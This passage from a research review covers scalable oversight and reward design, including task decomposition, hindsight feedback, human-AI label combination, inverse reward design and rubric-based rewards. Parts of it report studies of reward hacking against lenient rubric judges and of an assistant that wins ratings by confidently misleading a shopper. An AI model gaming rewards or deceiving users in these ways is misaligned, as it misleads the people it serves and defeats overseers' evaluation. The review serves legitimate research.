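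They leave open whether errors build up from one level to the next. If each level turned 2% of the correct verdicts it receives into wrong ones, and no level corrected earlier mistakes, about 18% of verdicts would be wrong after ten levels. If each level also corrected half of the wrong verdicts it receives, the share of wrong verdicts would settle at about 4%.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a single level of splitting questions into subtasks with human participants. GPT-5-mini took questions on which it had low confidence, divided each into about nine subtasks, gave roughly a fifth of these to people, and combined all the answers. The results were more accurate than the answers of people working without help by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that require a web search, but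 almost 42 points less accurate on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is rough because it comes from at most 30 questions.

On three sets of questions about detecting deception, splitting the questions into subtasks gave no improvement. Participants had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about the subject of the conversation instead. For a conversation about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening advice. People could have answered all of them correctly without considering whether the system was deceiving anyone.

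### When the parts stay fuzzy

Bowkis and colleagues object that dividing a hard-to-supervise task may leave parts that are still hard to supervise. For example, one part of a safety assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new system. Experts may disagree about that too, and a mistake there could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

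They also object to how existing methods recombine the parts. Debate suits a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every step is correct. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, and several of them may be wrong for the same reason, as when ten papers share a false assumption.

Supporters of splitting can reply that the parts don't have to be crisp. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, since splitting helps whenever people judge each part more accurately than the whole. It is not yet known whether people can do this in safety research. Leike and colleagues hope that helpers trained to look for one another's mistakes will stop small errors from growing.

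Varied judges may also share fewer blind spots. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven AI judges discussed a debate before giving their final answers. Panels drawn from different models, with different personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. Panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which may be noise. This supports using a mixture of judges, but a mixture doesn't help with an assumption that all the judges share.

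Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on problems that experts can judge but laypeople can't, to measure how much each method helps the laypeople. They also suggest that AI agents could replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies. People would then have fewer results to check and fewer hidden connections to consider.

### Judging after the consequences

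Evaluators can't learn from critiques or debates how advice will turn out. *RLHS* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see the consequences of the advice before they give their verdict.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with a certain feature, and the shop's records don't show whether a particular model has it. There is a 30% chance it does. Buying the television is worth 10 if it has the feature and −5 if it doesn't, while not buying is worth 0. An assistant that confidently claims the model has the feature persuades the shopper to buy, and gets a rating of 10 if the shopper rates the conversation straight away. An assistant that admits it doesn't know gets 0. But buying is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 on average, so ratings given after the purchase favour the honest assistant.

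Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated what happened next and collected hindsight feedback on the outcome. They tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Training on immediate feedback could make users more satisfied while leaving them worse off, and training on hindsight feedback substantially reduced this problem. Language models playing users gave much of the training feedback, but the researchers also ran a study with people.

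Hindsight gives the evaluator new information only if the simulation contains facts that the adviser's claims can't change. A simulated shop can reveal whether the television has the feature because the simulation's designers have decided the answer. They can't do the same for a new drug whose side effects are unknown. Liang and colleagues proved that hindsight can help even when the AI system predicts the outcomes itself, but evaluators then have to trust those predictions and won't see any consequence that the system fails to predict.

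### Combining human and AI judgements

People and AI systems could also judge the same work separately, and the final verdict would come from whichever is more likely to be right. *Human–AI complementarity* means that the combination is more accurate than the better of the two alone. This is possible only if they make different mistakes.

Xu and colleagues tested whether combining human judgments with GPT-5-mini's would be more accurate than using the model alone. They used 1,886 questions covering knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception, but left out 300 on which the model was almost always right. On the 952 test questions that remained, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of human participants was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination scored 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to show that such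 a difference was real.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which people and models were more evenly matched, including spotting lies, unsafe plans by AI agents and biased answers. Across 3,957 questions, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so using the people's answers on those questions and Sonnet's on the rest would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

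In practice, combining the answers didn't help. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even with the best selection rule for each, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. The rules relied mainly on confidence, which only weakly predicted whether an answer was right. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Xu and colleagues found that on deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether it was right.

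Shi and colleagues also gave people two kinds of AI help before they answered. One showed three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers the AI was confident about.

| Help | Human accuracy overall | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
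| Subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. With three possible answers, the share of all questions on which people were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. People's accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with possible answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. The comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the change.

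The subtasks often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. Listing alternative answers didn't encourage much independent judgement either. In a lie-detection test, when the AI's top answer was wrong but the right one was on the list, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions on which its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from people accepting correct suggestions.

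This kind of help can make human labels more accurate on average but less useful for training, because the labels then repeat more of the model's own errors. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They also cite a fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and other evidence without the model's verdict.

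Evidence doesn't always keep people from trusting a wrong answer, though. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online, some with guidance from the model on what to look for. With or without guidance, participants became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

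## Can written criteria and human judgement be combined?

Developers can reduce what evaluators have to judge by writing down the criteria that people can state and leaving the rest to judgement. Training already works this way to some extent. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue stories, labellers judged the style while a formula kept the text on topic. Whether combining the two methods helps depends on which mistakes it removes, since the combination can also keep some mistakes from each.

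### A written reward as evidence

People who write a reward function have certain situations in mind, and the formula may be meaningless outside them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the formula as evidence of what its designer wants, and not as the definition. The robot assumes that the designer chose a formula that leads to good behaviour in the environments she was thinking of:

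$$P(\text{written formula} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

Here $V$ is the true reward a robot would earn by following the written formula in those environments, and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to cross a yard. It can take six squares of dirt or a shortcut over four squares of grass. She writes a formula in which a square costs 1, or 3 if it is grass, so the robot takes the dirt route. She never thinks about lava, because the yard has none. The robot considers three possible true rewards, which it thinks equally likely at first:

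| Cost of a grass square | Cost of a lava square | Dirt route | Grass shortcut | Probability given the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 47% |
| 3 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 47% |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6% |

The last column assumes that $\beta = 1$ and that she chose from a set of formulas, with one leading to each route. The formula is strong evidence that she dislikes grass, but the first two rows stay equally likely because they differ only on lava.

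Later, the robot reaches a yard where the direct path has three squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour has six squares of dirt. If the robot takes the formula literally, it counts the lava as an ordinary square and takes the direct path, for a total penalty of 4. If it plans for the worst plausible case, the direct path could carry a penalty of 23, so it takes the detour.

In simulated maps like this one, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that cautious robots entered lava less often than literal ones, even when the robots had no lava detector and only 50 sensor readings for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into known terrain types. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robots, and the sorted terrain made it harder for the cautious ones to work out what they should be unsure about. The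 researchers chose the formulas themselves, so the experiment didn't test real designers.

The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it could ask the designer about unfamiliar things, so that a person judges each new case when it comes up.

Inverse reward design therefore helps when the designer's formula omits something that was absent when she wrote it, but not when the formula is wrong about something that was present, because the method assumes that the formula worked well in the setting she wrote it for. If she doesn't notice that her formula makes a car crash too often, the car will treat the formula as evidence that she doesn't mind crashes. The method also needs the true reward to be among the possibilities the robot considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that these can include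 rewards the designer could not have written.

### One environment at a time

A single reward formula has to balance every criterion in every environment, and a change that fixes one environment may break another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate formula for each environment. They then used inverse reward design to work out the true reward that best explained all the formulas together.

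For example, suppose one room contains a table and a vase, and the robot moves correctly if the penalty for approaching the vase is at least twice the penalty for the table. Another room contains the vase and a person, where the person's penalty must be at least three times the vase's. Each ratio is easy to find by trial. Together they imply that the person's penalty should be at least six times the table's, even though neither room contains both a person and a table.

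Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on a grid world and 60 people on a simulated robot arm. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders until they were satisfied with the resulting path. Everyone tried both methods. Working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments.

Part of the benefit could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, so the researchers applied the same inference to the single formulas. The separate formulas still did better.

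The advantage depended on the task. It mostly disappeared when every environment contained all five types of terrain, because participants then had to balance all five anyway. It also disappeared when each environment contained only two, which made the trade-offs trivial. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the method no longer saved a significant amount of time but still produced better rewards.

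Participants never had to decide what they wanted, because the researchers showed them the ideal path and asked for a formula that reproduced it. The study therefore shows that the method reduces errors in balancing criteria. The method doesn't correct errors in judging which path is best, and it can't add a criterion that has no slider.

### Checking a formula against people's preferences

Human judgements can also reveal a bad formula before anyone trains a system on it. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a formula agrees with a person about pairs of recorded attempts. The person picks the better attempt in each pair, and the formula ranks the same two attempts by total reward. The score is

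$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which they agree, $Q$ is the number on which they disagree, $X_0$ counts pairs that only the formula ties, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that only the person ties. If they agree on 12 of 15 pairs and disagree on three, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

The check comparing a parked car with a crashed one works the same way but uses only one pair. Seven of the nine driving rewards would have scored −1 on it.

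In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, had picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, along with the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw the alignment score.

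Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score, and 20% of the time otherwise. Designers who saw the score also reported 30% lower mental workload. The score only summarised disagreements that both groups could have counted themselves.

The groups were tiny, and the difference in landings was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The average and standard error for the group without the score suggest that one of its five members wrote a reward that almost always worked, while the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. If one more member had written a working reward, the group's average would have doubled.

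Even with the score, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had an algorithm choose the weights that agreed best with all 148 comparisons, so that people write the list of features and their comparisons determine how much each one counts. Agents trained on these weights landed on the pad 70% of the time. However, agents trained on the game's own reward function, a well-written formula, landed successfully 100% of the time.

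Comparing a formula with people's preferences helps designers correct badly chosen weights. But a formula can match the expert's preferences on all 15 pairs and still reward bad behaviour that none of the clips shows. The researchers proved that random mistakes by the expert don't change which reward is best in an idealised version of their algorithm, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. If the expert is consistently wrong about something, however, formulas that share the error get higher scores.

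### Turning a checklist into a reward

A rubric states criteria in words and leaves a judge to decide whether an answer meets them. In training, the judge is usually a language model, because people can't grade answers fast enough. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each question its own rubric and calculated the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

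where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall had a weight of 0.9.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommends the full 780 can still get 1 for using the right formula and 0.7 for using the patient's data correctly, which makes its reward 1.7/5.3 = 0.32.

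Another criterion, worth 0.7, requires the steps of the calculation followed by the safer dose. The bad answer includes only the steps, so it should fail this criterion. If a lenient judge passes it anyway, the reward rises to 0.45. The reward therefore depends on the judge's mistakes as well as on the weights the rubric's author chose.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which left the weighing to the judge. This generally worked better than adding up fixed weights. The table shows how models trained with such ratings scored on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark:

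| What the judge had during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped, but a reference answer alone provided most of the improvement. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on rubrics. In a separate test, criteria for avoiding pitfalls made no difference to the score. The researchers think this is because writing a useful pitfall criterion requires predicting how the model will go wrong. Anyone writing an explicit objective has the same problem.

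### Lenient judges and missing criteria

A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves one out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by comparing the training judge with three stronger models.

When a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward, the reward kept rising but stronger judges measured much less improvement. On medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak judge newly accepted as met at each stage of training, from 39% to 65%. The weak judge's common mistakes included accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion and crediting something the answer only implied. With a better training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

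The better judge didn't solve the problem of missing criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in this experiment, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on including particular statements, so the model learned to write long answers with many claims. Its answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate.

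Applying a rubric more strictly can't fix this, because the answers do contain the required statements. *RubricArmor* (2026) attempts to repair such defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead randomly omits some criteria at each step, to give the model less chance to exploit any particular rubric.

### Adding criteria in stages

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tried adding criteria gradually. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short stories, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot. A story that won five of its seven comparisons scored 5/7 for that criterion.

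Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always had half of the total weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally. With four criteria, the newest had a weight of 1/2 and the other three had 1/6 each.

The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, even though the stories kept improving on that criterion. This is over-optimisation of a written criterion, and adding a new one changes the target before the decline begins.

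Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2, not the annotators, compared the new method's stories with those of a model trained on a fixed rubric, and preferred the new method's 71.4% of the time. On HealthBench, the new method improved the original model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric.

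Comparing stories in pairs mattered more for fiction, and adding criteria in stages mattered more for medical answers. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because medical criteria are easier to check. A judge can tell whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing another answer, but it is harder to judge a plot without another to compare it with.

This method makes it harder for the model to exploit a single criterion, and it doesn't need absolute scores. People still have to write the list of criteria, and the method can't supply any that they leave out. The judge also doesn't change during training, so it never learns to recognise flaws that it couldn't recognise at the start.

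### When written principles conflict

Some developers also write general principles for how a model should behave in any conversation, in documents called constitutions or model specifications. Models often judge whether an answer follows these principles, and developers use the judgements in training.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%. The model must either follow the instruction or warn that the claim may be wrong.

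The researchers tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (itself one of the five) as judges. They expected requests on which the five models behaved very differently to expose problems in the specification. If the models try a wide range of answers and all of them fail, perhaps no answer can satisfy every principle. All five failed on 9.7% of the requests where their behaviour differed most and 0.7% of those where it differed least. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that directly contradicted each other.

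They also found that on some requests the models gave very different answers that all passed, so the specification offered little guidance on which was best.

The judges also had trouble applying the principles. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the wording differently. The 9.7% is based on majority votes, and it rises to 49.4% if an objection from any one judge counts as a failure. The requests were designed to create conflicts, so neither figure measures how often a specification fails in ordinary use.

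With general principles, the writers don't have to foresee every request, and all judges start from the same point. But when two principles conflict, the judge has to decide which matters more. Training then teaches the model the judge's priorities, which may not be what the writers wanted.

### Leaving the checkable part to a program

Some criteria don't need a judge, because a program can check them. Gunjal and colleagues point out that training on such a check is the same as using a rubric with a single program-checked criterion.

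Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and two are right. A check that looks only at the final answer gives the right answers 1 and the wrong ones 0. GRPO reinforces answers that score above the group's average, so it reinforces both right answers equally, even if one explains the solution clearly and the other reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, makes the same point about such checks.

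The developer can add a judge's score for the explanation, from 0 to 1, to a correctness score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a weight of 0.3 on the judge's score, a right answer with a terrible explanation gets 1, and a wrong answer with a perfect explanation gets 0.3. With a weight of 1.5, the wrong answer gets 1.5, which is more than the right answer gets, so training favours convincing mistakes. Multiplying the two scores avoids this, because a wrong answer then gets 0 no matter how good its explanation is.

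The balance also changes as the model improves. Once all four answers are right, the check gives them the same score and no longer affects which ones GRPO reinforces. The judge's score alone then determines what the model learns from that problem, so the model also learns any mistakes in that score.

Developers can also divide the work by type of question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes an experiment that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either method alone.

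An automatic check prevents the errors people make when they are tired or swayed by a confident tone, but only in the parts of the work it covers. It also repeats any mistake made in writing it. For example, a software test may accept unfinished code, or a formal statement may not match the original claim. People still have to judge whatever the check doesn't cover, and they can still make errors there.
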